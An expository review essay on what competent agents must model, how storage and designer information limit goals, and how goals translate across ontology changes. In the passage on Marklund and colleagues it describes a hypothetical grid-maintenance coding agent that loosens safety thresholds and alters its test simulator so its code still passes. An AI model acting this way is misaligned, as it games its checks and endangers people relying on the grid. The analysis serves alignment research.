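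If the goals refer to observations instead, the result no longer holds. When all states look the same, every policy produces the same observations, so an optimal agent doesn't need to know anything about the transitions. AIXI has this kind of goal, and an agent's competence at it is no reason to expect the agent to have a detailed model of what lies behind its percepts.

Nayebi defines goals on observations and asks what an agent's memory must then contain. If opposite bets are clearly best after two different histories, an agent with the same memory state after both must do badly in at least one case. But simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities. The same bet is best whether an event has probability 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi proves that two worlds can agree on every such bet and still differ in their probabilities. Letting the agent choose between the event and a lottery with a known chance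 of winning solves this problem. For example, if the lottery's chance is 0.8, the agent should choose the event only in the second case. These choices reveal only the probabilities of future observations, though, and different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations, as with the renamed lamps.

Even where an agent can find out about a difference, it may not need to remember it. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that isn't told which of several worlds it is in. Suppose the kitchen door opens with a push in one house and a pull in another, and the wrong action greatly reduces performance. An agent that does well enough in both houses must, at least with some probability, be in different memory states when it reaches the door. If the houses differ only in whether a radio is on, the same actions work in both and the agent's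 memory may be the same. Yamin and colleagues can recover the local transition probabilities only if the memory also contains enough to predict the results of extra goals that test single steps. If those goals test few distinctions, they reveal only coarse features of the transitions.

The same pattern appears in an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine presents. An agent with a known utility function has to choose well when someone changes the mechanisms of its environment and tells it what changed. If it always chooses optimally, its choices almost always determine an exact causal model, but only of the variables that influence its utility.

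A competent agent must therefore draw the distinctions that its tasks test. In the world of lamps, six goals were enough to separate all the outcomes. An agent that had to act differently for each lamp at each moment would need a one-to-one φ, but nobody gives an agent tasks that depend on every physical detail of its world. Drawing fewer distinctions can even help. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents which carry out intentions expressed in language must have partial models, covering the states and actions relevant to those intentions. In tabletop robotics tasks, such models led to higher rewards than full ones.

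Real agents are also good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if a suboptimal agent's choices depend only on the current state and its goal, no δ below 1 bounds its shortfall at every goal depth. Small shortfalls can compound. An agent that is 99% as likely as an optimal one to succeed at each of 500 steps is less than 1% as likely to succeed at all of them. This weakens the case for expecting a mediocre agent to reveal an arbitrarily accurate model at great enough depth, because its δ may rise as the goals get deeper. The result doesn't refute the theorem, which also covers agents that remember their history, and whose proof uses only a small set of goals.

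Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using only goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition. For δ below 1/2, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

In their experiments at depth 100, this bound was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the bound of Richens and colleagues. They also put a key and a door at certified transitions of a maze with 625 states, and the agent consistently found near-optimal routes. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent often got stuck in loops. But certification requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, in advance, so the method can check an agent's knowledge of a world the examiner already understands but is little help with a world that nobody understands.

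### One behaviour, many pairs of model and goal

All these results assume that the agent's goals are known. Levine points out that if neither the goals nor the agent's model is known, behaviour alone cannot determine both, because many combinations of goals and model are consistent with the same behaviour.

Suppose a robot always takes apricots from the bowl and never from the crate. It may value sound fruit at 10 and believe that 90% of the fruit in the bowl is sound, compared with 30% in the crate. Or it may value mouldy fruit at 10 and believe that 90% of the fruit in the bowl is mouldy, compared with 30% in the crate. Either way, an apricot from the bowl has an expected value of 9, and one from the crate has an expected value of 3.

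There is a general recipe for such pairs. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of the outcomes, and move both the probabilities and the values along with it:

P′(σ(w) | a) = P(w | a) and U′(σ(w)) = U(w).

Every action a then has the same expected utility under P′ and U′ as under P and U, so the agent chooses the same actions. This problem is separate from the merging of outcomes. Relabelling does not merge outcomes, so an agent with a one-to-one φ may use either pair.

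The statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that assigns an agent a unique utility function and unique beliefs. But Richens and colleagues note that the theorem requires the agent's ranking of all its possible actions, whereas behaviour shows only which action it prefers most. The theorem also relies on strong axioms of rationality and does not establish that the beliefs are true. They think it may be possible to fit a model and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random.

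Mistakes can therefore look like competence. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent falls far enough short on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world under which the same behaviour counts as competent. For example, the behaviour of the robot that pushes a locked door forever would make sense if each push had an even chance of opening the door. An observer who assumes the robot is competent will conclude that the door is merely stiff.

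Knowing the true transition probabilities helps an observer identify the goal, but one environment is usually not enough. According to Richens and colleagues, an observer can fully determine an agent's reward function only by knowing its optimal policy in several environments. For example, if the observer puts sound apricots in the crate and mouldy ones in the bowl, and makes sure the robot knows this, the robot's next choice will show which kind it wants.

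## How do representational resources limit the goals an agent can have?

An agent's goals depend on what it can store, what it can compute and what its designer can tell it, and a goal can be easy in one of these respects but hard in another. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, so a designer can easily state the goal of winning and a small computer can store it, but no computer can work out the best move in every position. A table that marks each of a trillion outcomes as good or bad at random takes almost no computation to look up, but it takes a trillion bits to store, and the designer has to supply all of them. A robot with plenty of memory and a fast processor may still have the wrong goal because its designer had time to answer only a thousand questions.

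Storage limits an agent's goals more tightly than the number of cells in its ontology does. An agent that uses 10 bits to describe outcomes has 1,024 descriptions, so its ontology can express 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no goals. If it keeps its goal in another 100 bits of memory, those bits can distinguish at most 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Almost all the goals its ontology can express are therefore too long for it to hold. It can hold only goals that a short rule captures, such as "as many switches on as possible".

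### A world bigger than any agent

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the "big world hypothesis" in 2024. As *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises it, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent perceives it as always changing. The agent can perceive change even when nothing changes. Suppose a city has a thousand fruit stalls with fixed prices, and a robot can remember only ten prices. Whenever it returns to a stall whose price it has forgotten, the price seems new. The robot does better to keep relearning the prices of nearby stalls than to memorise ten prices permanently.

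Researchers have usually modelled an agent's limited capacity by setting a limit on its memory, computation or energy. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that such limits can be arbitrary and that they restrict what one can gain by making the agent larger. They instead model the agent as part of the computation of an infinite environment, so every agent is smaller than its environment without an explicit limit.

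The environment can run any algorithm, and every part of it follows the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white squares in which each square's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of the environment, with some squares for input, some for output and some for its internal state. If x is the input and θ the internal state, the agent's output is π(x, θ) and its next internal state is u(x, θ). The environment's rule computes both functions, so the agent has no separate computer.

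Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (an MDP in which it sees only part of the state) if the input squares are exactly the squares outside its internal state that can influence that state during one update. An embedded agent can therefore have well-defined inputs and outputs, although only somebody who can see the grid can check that the condition holds.

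A finite patch has finitely many internal states, which limits what the agent can do as well as what it can describe. An agent with three bits of internal memory has eight states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within eight steps and then repeat itself, so it cannot ring a bell on every ninth step unless it has a clock to watch. The agent also has a minimum size, so it cannot read or change arbitrarily small parts of its environment. One step of the agent may take several steps of the environment, so events can begin and end between two observations.

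To measure how well an agent can keep adapting, Lewandowski and colleagues propose "interactivity". Let p be the agent's past inputs and outputs, and f its next T inputs and outputs. Then

interactivity = K(f) − K(f | p),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that prints f, and K(f | p) is the length of the shortest program that prints f when given p. A robot that always presses the same button scores close to zero because K(f) is small. A robot that presses buttons at random also scores close to zero, because its past is no help in predicting its future. A robot that repeats a patternless sequence of 1,000 presses, each of one of two buttons, scores nearly 1,000 bits if it has performed the sequence before, since a program can copy the sequence from the past. It is doubtful whether this robot is adapting to anything, and Lewandowski and colleagues themselves call the link between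 interactivity and adaptation speculative.

They prove that, up to constants, an agent's maximum interactivity lies between αC and C, where C is its capacity and α is some fraction below 1. But the proof of the upper limit assumes the agent produces all of the behaviour, while the definition also counts its inputs. A tiny agent whose environment kept repeating a million-bit message to it would seem to exceed the limit. The result looks safer for an agent that observes only its own actions, which is the case they tested.

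In the experiment, each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, and a linear predictor forecast future actions. A neural network that looked ten steps ahead was trained to choose actions that a frozen copy of the predictor would forecast badly but a copy that kept learning would forecast well. A deep linear network kept producing such actions, which resembled a changing wave. A network with standard nonlinear units did not, and its score collapsed. The linear network's score rose a lot with added layers and slightly with added width. The networks had at most four layers, but training over ten steps made them behave like networks with up to 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues think the resulting instability may partly explain why the nonlinear network failed.

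They also prove that an agent that seeks interactivity does worse if it stops learning. This follows from its goal, because once the predictor stops learning, the two copies make the same errors and the score is zero. The result doesn't hold for every goal in a big world. For example, a thermostat on an infinite grid needs three descriptions and a fixed rule, whatever happens elsewhere. A big world is a problem for an agent only if its goal depends on more of the world than it can keep track of.

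### Which distinctions are worth a bit?

An agent that cannot store everything has to decide what to leave out. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, gives a way to do so. Let M be the true environment and M̂ the agent's simplified model of it. The mutual information I(M; M̂) is the number of bits that M̂ carries about M on average, and d(M, M̂) is what the agent loses by planning with M̂ when the truth is M. The agent should choose M̂ to minimise

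E[d(M, M̂)] + λ · I(M; M̂),

where E stands for the average and λ is the price of a bit.

*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) applies this to agents that learn models. It measures d by differences in value, following the idea of value equivalence. Two models are value-equivalent if they assign the same values to the plans under consideration, even if they disagree about everything else. The paper allows approximate equivalence for agents that lack the resources for an exactly equivalent model.

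For example, suppose a robot enters an unfamiliar house. The kitchen door opens with a push or a pull, the fruit in the bowl is sound or mouldy, and the radio is on or off. The three facts are independent, and the two possibilities for each are equally likely. A mistake about the door lowers the robot's utility by 10, a mistake about the fruit lowers it by 2, and a mistake about the radio has no effect on it. If the robot's model omits a fact, the robot guesses and is wrong half the time.

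| What the model records | Bits | Expected loss | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 18 |
| Door and fruit | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Door only | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Fruit only | 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 7 | 11 |
| Nothing | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The radio is never worth recording. As the penalty per bit (λ) rises, the robot stops recording the fruit, then the door. The theory also allows unreliable records. A record of the fruit that is right nine times in ten carries about 0.53 bits and has an expected loss of 0.2. At λ = 0.5, recording the door exactly and the fruit with 90% accuracy gives a total of about 0.97, slightly better than recording both exactly.

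The loss d depends on the goal, so the agent needs a goal before it can decide what to discard. If the designer left mould out of the goal, the robot would save one bit by no longer recording whether fruit is mouldy. An agent with limited storage can therefore lose the distinctions somebody would need to correct the goal later.

The formula also leaves out how much computation is required. As with merging states, the agent may have to solve the full problem before it knows which details don't matter.

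People seem to make a similar trade-off. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), a paper in *Nature*, Ho and colleagues asked participants to find their way through mazes on a screen. Their model scores each simplified map of a maze by

the value of the plan it leads to − the cost of the map,

where the cost rises with the number of obstacles on the map, and the plan has to work in the real maze. If a maze has six obstacles and only two are near any sensible route, a map with those two leads to the same route as the full map at a third of the cost. Participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and they reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model's best maps include.

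These experiments are about maps, though, not goals. The experimenters set the goal of reaching a certain place in the maze, and it stayed the same whatever participants left off their maps. Someone who overlooks an obstacle may take a worse route, but she still knows where she is trying to go.

### Modelling only what one will do

An agent can also save memory by ignoring actions it never takes. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this reduces an infinite model to a finite one. The environment is in effect a hidden switch. The action "reset" sets the switch by a coin toss, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the switch that is sometimes wrong.

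Suppose the reading is wrong 20% of the time. After a reset and one reading of "on", the probability that the switch is on is 0.8. A second "on" after a hold raises it to 0.94, and a third raises it to 0.985. Further "on" readings keep raising the probability, but it never reaches 1. Each probability gives a different prediction for the next reading, so a model that covers all possible sequences of actions needs infinitely many states.

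Baltieri and colleagues then connect the switch to a simple controller with three memory states. The controller resets, holds once or twice, and resets again. Since long runs of holds never occur, a model of the controller and the switch together needs only five states. A model of the switch alone, restricted to the actions that the controller might take next, needs six. The extra state stands for whatever would follow an action that the controller never takes at that point. Baltieri and colleagues prove that such a restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model.

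The restriction limits which goals the agent can consider. Suppose somebody wants to be 99% sure of the switch's position. Four readings that agree would give a probability of 0.996, but the controller gets at most three readings between resets, and three give at most 0.985. No state in the restricted model corresponds to being 99% sure, and the model makes no predictions about a third hold. An agent with only this model could predict the results of its usual behaviour as well as anyone could, but it could not discover that one more hold would achieve the goal.

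An agent that must succeed at many different goals cannot economise in this way. Cifuentes and others have shown that one can compute an approximate model of the environment from the choices of an agent that succeeds at enough goals. An agent that cannot store the information in that model therefore cannot succeed at all of those goals, although it may be able to store what it needs for any one of them.

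### How much must a designer say?

Even an agent with ample memory and computing power needs a source for its goal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information about the goal a designer must supply. They call an objective consequentialist if it gives each outcome a number that does not depend on how the outcome came about. Other objectives score actions directly, for example by how closely those actions match what a person would do. Both kinds of objective are functions of outcomes if outcomes are complete histories, which include the agent's actions. In the paper's main example, an outcome is a sequence of future observations.

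The function r* represents the designer's wishes by giving each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer fixes the agent's proxy, r̂, before the agent learns how its environment works. After learning this, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected r̂. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures how much information the proxy contains about the designer's wishes, and a fixed-length message from the designer must contain at least that many bits. A thousand yes-or-no answers, for example, can convey at most 1,000 bits. If the message's length can vary, its average length can be slightly less than I(r*; r̂), by at most about 21 bits when I(r*; r̂) is a million bits.

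Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between two bounds. The upper bound, V₀, is the expected value of the best policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of r*. Such a policy is usually useless but harmless, like a robot with random settings that falls over and stays there. The lower bound is V̄ + σ̄/2, where V̄ is the expected value of the best reward function unrelated to r* and σ̄ is the standard deviation. A very capable agent that maximises such a reward function is more dangerous because it will rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

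Their main theorem gives the number of bits that the agent needs to reach this threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · [V† log(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log((1 − V†)/(1 − q))].

Here q is V̄ + σ̄/2, and the logarithms are in base 2. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

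If V† is 0.5 and q is 0.001, the term in square brackets is about 4 bits. If p is also 0.001, the designer has to supply at least 4,000 bits.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose the outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups, and the agent will be able to reach only the outcomes in one group. It will choose the outcome in that group with the highest r̂. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so she has to make sure a good outcome has the highest r̂ in enough of the groups, which takes about 4 bits per group on average. Marklund and colleagues call this a contingency plan.

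They illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer who foresaw either trick could rule it out, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

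The severity of this problem depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take far fewer bits than specifying one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to pick out a safe one, however long its full description. With the values of V† and q used above, even an attainability of one in a billion gives 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about somebody's wishes, but not an astronomical amount. Picking out each outcome would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare. They may be, since most possible sequences of observations are noise, but this needs an argument.

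### When outcomes resemble one another

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned one mouldy apricot is bad would learn nothing about the next one. In real wishes, the values of outcomes are related. For example, the instruction "no mouldy fruit" settles the values of an enormous number of outcomes at once.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes grouped into cells. They assume that r* is constant on each cell, that the values of different cells are independent, and that the agent knows which outcomes belong to which cell. The first assumption is also the condition for a coarse-grained goal to lose nothing. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. A cell is at least as easy to reach as any single outcome in it, so the bound either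 shrinks or stays the same.

They nevertheless argue that grouping is unlikely to help much. For deterministic environments, they assume that all outcomes in a cell are equally attainable, so the agent can bring about either all of them or none. The cell is then as hard to reach as a single outcome.

Much depends on this assumption. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the chance that at least one is attainable is also one in a million, and 1/p is a million. If each is attainable independently of the others, that chance is about 63%, and 1/p is about 1.6.

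The cell "a sound apricot is on the plate" is much closer to the second case. It includes every arrangement of dust on the floor. The robot can hardly ever produce one particular arrangement, but it can nearly always produce some outcome in the cell. The assumption therefore fails for the details that people don't care about, which are the reason for grouping outcomes. The assumption is more plausible for a cell such as "a drug cures this cancer", because if no such drug is possible, every outcome in the cell is impossible for the same reason. The claim that grouping doesn't help is still the weakest step in the argument.

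The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the cells from the start, which makes the designer's task look too easy. A real designer might have to explain them. If the robot has no concept of mould, she has to convey the boundary between sound and mouldy fruit, which takes bits that the theorem's bit count excludes.

The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what is attainable, which makes her task look harder than it is. Kitchens mostly contain things people want to eat, so what a robot can reach in a kitchen is some evidence of what its owner likes.

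### A better agent with the same message

More memory and computing power would let the agent describe outcomes more finely and plan better, but would add nothing to the designer's message. In Marklund and colleagues' setting, they can even make matters worse, because a better planner finds more of the errors in the proxy. The theorem applies to an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy exactly. Marklund and colleagues note that AI systems are often trained for a limited time and then run with fixed parameters, so they do not explicitly maximise a consequentialist objective when in use.

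They also prove that a short message can be useful to a weaker agent. If the agent has to stay close to the best uninformed policies, then for any number of bits above zero, some proxy with at most that many bits does better than V₀. This requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some of the uninformed policies must turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't show how large the improvement is, and it may be tiny with very few bits.

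A designer has an easier task if she can wait to specify the goal until she knows which outcomes are attainable. In the example, first finding out which of the 1,000 groups was attainable would lower the bound from 4,000 bits to about 4. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that agents keep learning what people want while they act, for instance by asking about outcomes they are unsure of. But this works only if the agent asks before doing something irreversible and the designer understands the outcome well enough to answer.

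## What happens to the goal when the agent's ontology changes?

An agent that learns may start to describe the world in new terms, while its goal still assigns numbers only to descriptions in the old ones. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In its example, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designer defined the goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms, and the agent can't evaluate any plan until it has translated the goal.

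Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world consists of everyday objects with shapes and colours. A prankster upgrades the model to particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects as input, so it crashes when it receives particles. This is a fairly mild outcome because the owner will notice it. The wiki entry *Ontological crisis* warns that a change in an agent's goal could also go undetected until something goes wrong.

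A goal about percepts, like AIXI's, avoids the problem, since the agent's possible percepts stay the same whatever it believes about their causes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the environment itself.

### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc wants a programmer to write a utility function for an ontology she understands, and an algorithm to translate it into other ontologies. His method deals with two finite-state models, an old one and a new one, which have the same actions and percepts. In each model, the world's state is hidden from the agent. At every step, the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent receives a percept that depends on the new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, lists the probability of each percept in each state.

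To translate the goal, the agent needs a map B that leads back from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, so it may send a new state to one old state with probability 0.5 and to another with probability 0.5. The value of a new state s is then the average

U₁(s) = Σ B(t | s) · U₀(t), summed over all old states t.

De Blanc requires B to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they differ only in those names, B must pair each new state with its old counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, B must come close to this pairing. Nobody needs to switch to a renamed copy of the same model, but De Blanc includes the isomorphic case because it is a special case of the requirement about similar models. That requirement matters because two good models of the same reality should resemble each other.

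An isomorphism has an inverse, so the algorithm also looks for a forward map, F, from old states to new ones. It chooses B and F so that each model can simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result into the new model. F T₀ˣ B should therefore be close to T₁ˣ. Likewise, B T₁ˣ F should be close to T₀ˣ, and the two models should predict similar percepts after translation.

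De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) · log(p(i) / q(i)).

It is zero if p and q are the same, and it is infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The algorithm then minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ F T₀ˣ B) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀ B) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ B T₁ˣ F) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ F).

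The comparisons above follow the paper's text rather than its printed formula. The formula has an extra map in both percept terms, so the matrix sizes don't match for multiplication.

### The corridor

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions.

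The program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several local optima, and the best of ten runs produced this map:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gives 1 to old position 4 and 0 to the rest, so the translated goal gives 1 to new position 5 and 0 to the rest. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, because its percepts distinguish that position from the others in both models. If B mapped new position 5 anywhere other than old position 4, the translated model would predict the wrong percept.

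A goal about a middle position translates less well. Suppose the agent wanted to stand at old position 2. The translated goal gives 1 to new position 2 and 0.503 to new position 3. All the middle positions look the same to the agent, so it can tell them apart only by the effects of its movements. New position 2 is one step from the left end, as old position 2 was, and new position 4 is one step from the right end, as old position 3 was. New position 3 is two steps from both ends. No old position was, so the algorithm divides new position 3 about equally between old positions 2 and 3.

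If the agent can walk to new position 2 without penalty, the division doesn't matter. If each step carries a penalty of 0.6, an agent in the centre will stay there and count its goal as half achieved. There is no fact about whether the centre is really old position 2, so the 0.503 is not a probability, though it looks like one. A different goal, "stand somewhere between the ends", carries over almost perfectly, because all three middle positions get a value of about 1.

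De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. His matrices do this for the ends, but they return the new centre to itself only 28% of the time. They also predict movement from the centre poorly. A step to the right from there always leads to new position 4, but multiplying the matrices gives that result a probability of only 36% and gives the right end about 50%.

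Even the right end is somewhat ambiguous. Old position 4 was the right end, but it was also three steps from the left end, and in the longer corridor that second description fits new position 4. De Blanc says one could defend standing there by "stretching plausibility a bit". Neither model includes the designer's reason for choosing the right end. If she chose it because a lamp hangs three steps from the left wall, new position 4 is correct and the algorithm's answer is wrong.

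Relying on structure alone can also change the goal when the ontology has not changed. If two lamps behave alike and the agent can see only how many are on, a map that swaps them gets a perfect score, so the algorithm could turn "the first lamp is on" into "the second lamp is on". Matching the lamps by name would prevent this, but De Blanc's first requirement excludes it.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. It covers only this kind of model, and he leaves open how to handle new sensors or motors, time steps of different lengths, and continuous models. He also asks whether uncertainty about which model is correct differs from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model. Later proposals include looking for concepts that different good models would share (natural latents) and defining goals on the computations that the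 universe runs (infra-Bayesian physicalism).

### Diamonds and carbon atoms

The best-known thought experiment is the diamond maximiser in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*. The task is to describe a program that, given unlimited computing power, turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Unlike human values, the amount of diamond seems easy to define precisely, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Any remaining difficulty should therefore come from the ontology.

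Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. The agent's model represents each atom by its atomic number, which is 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. This definition is correct in that ontology. When the agent learns nuclear physics, its new model lists protons, neutrons and electrons instead. None of the entries is a carbon atom, so the count either crashes, as in the robot that collected change, or returns zero for every plan.

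It is common sense that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, along with its electrons, and that the agent should count those, but an instruction to count 6s doesn't imply this. According to Arbital, which calls the missing step "utility rebinding", nobody has even a candidate formula for it. That slightly understates the work of de Blanc, who did propose a method, although it is a long way from handling diamonds.

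One could try to avoid the problem by keeping the ontology fixed. AIXI-atomic is a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms, so the count applies to each of them. The thought experiment generously assumes that the rules of these universes reproduce everything the programmers have observed so far, that each universe contains the agent's computer, and that a known rule converts simulated light on its webcam into percepts.

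The agent's hypotheses only describe universes made of classical atoms, so none of them describes ours. The agent therefore has to explain the results of quantum experiments with classical atoms. According to Arbital, the simplest such explanation is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to produce diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Nobody can say what it would do in our universe, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamond here.

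AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis, because its goal applies to every hypothesis it considers. Its fixed ontology keeps the goal well defined, but the goal no longer has anything to do with the carbon in our world.

Arbital also points out that the fault could lie in either the agent's beliefs or its values. An agent that assigns zero probability to universes made of quarks acts just like one that believes in them but values them all equally. Suppose the second agent is 99.9% sure of quarks and gives every quark universe the value c. One plan makes a billion tonnes of diamond if there are quarks and none otherwise. Another makes a single gram of diamond, and only if atoms are fundamental. The first plan is worth 0.999c and the second 0.999c plus a thousandth of the value of a gram, so the agent chooses the second.

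In the comments on the article, one critic calls the problem an artefact of the toy example. The critic argues that writing a definition of diamond into a fixed ontology is an obvious dead end, and that an agent that learned what a word refers to from its percepts could use the same mechanism again after a change in physics. This is a good objection to hand-written definitions. Arbital makes similar suggestions, such as identifying diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds and asking the programmers about ambiguous cases. But an agent that relearns a concept from examples still has to decide about cases the examples don't cover, and a new ontology can produce many of those.

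### Old cells that split

Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds. A diamond maximiser that knows only about atoms cannot describe the difference. Once it learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether a carbon-14 atom counts as carbon. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We could know everything about the animal's brain and abilities and still have to decide how much to care about it.

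Economists who study what happens when people become aware of new possibilities distinguish two kinds of growing awareness. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes them as refinement, which gives an agent finer descriptions of the same possibilities, and expansion, which adds possibilities. The hardest case for a goal is when the agent replaces its ontology and some old cells have no counterpart in the new one.

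A new ontology refines an old one if each old cell is a union of new cells. Some function r then maps every new description to an old one, and the goal g(r(d)) gives every outcome the value it had before. The change in the corridor is not a refinement, because the new centre does not lie within any one old position.

A pure refinement therefore never forces a crisis, but g(r(d)) is only one of many ways to extend the goal. Take the robot that valued a fresh apricot at 9 and dried apricots at 6, and suppose it learns to distinguish sound fruit from mouldy fruit. Nine in ten apricots in the bowl are sound, compared with three in ten in the crate. Even if we insist that fruit from the bowl must still be worth 9 on average, the new values only have to satisfy

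0.9 × (value of sound fruit) + 0.1 × (value of mouldy fruit) = 9.

| Extension | Sound | Mouldy | Average from the bowl | Average from the crate | Choice if the bowl is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mould doesn't matter | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Crate |
| Mould is slightly bad | 9.4 | 5.4 | 9 | 6.6 | Crate |
| Mould is very bad | 10 | 0 | 9 | 3 | Dried apricots |
| Mould is a delicacy | 8 | 18 | 9 | 15 | Crate |

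All four are fully consistent with the old goal. The designer intended the third, but the only number she gave the robot was 9.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) requires even less. It uses Jeffrey-Bolker theory, which assigns values to propositions, and its condition is that an option's present value must equal the value the agent expects to give it after thinking it through. A robot meets this condition if it now values fruit from the bowl at 9 and thinks it equally likely that it will come to value it at 8 or at 10, even though its value will change either way.

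They prove that, under broad conditions, an agent should expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they distinguish different ways of dividing it. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one division suits both. An agent gains because it can choose the better part of what used to be a single option. But it measures that gain by its refined values. A robot that decides mould is a delicacy also gains, since it can now pick out the mouldy apricots at 18 each. The theorem is therefore a reason to refine one's values, but it doesn't settle which refinement to adopt.

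Other work on awareness deals more fully with the outcomes that a change leaves alone. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's theorem under changing awareness*, gives six axioms under which the utilities of unaffected outcomes change only in scale and zero point, as temperatures do when converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, take as an axiom that the agent's ranking of lotteries does not depend on which acts it is considering. If the robot satisfies such axioms, it will still prefer dried apricots to an empty plate. This guarantee does not cover the value of mouldy fruit, because the cell that contained it has split.

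### Old cells with no counterpart

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes someone who values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The article recommends that she value the motion as she valued the heat, since heat was always that motion, rather than conclude that warmth doesn't exist and stop caring about it. By default, if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y replaces X in the utility function. The article presents this as advice and says that consistency doesn't require it, since a person who stops caring about warmth is as consistent as one who values moving particles.

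The default is harder to apply if she had also counted the "heat" of chili peppers as warmth, because then one old concept corresponds to two unrelated physical ones. It fails completely if she had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had come to value that fluid, because caloric doesn't exist. Arbital lists three options for this case. She can give up the value, look for the thing most like caloric, perhaps electricity, or return to the feeling of warmth that led her to care about caloric and attach that feeling to the motion of particles. Arbital describes the last option as the most appealing when the mistake was factual.

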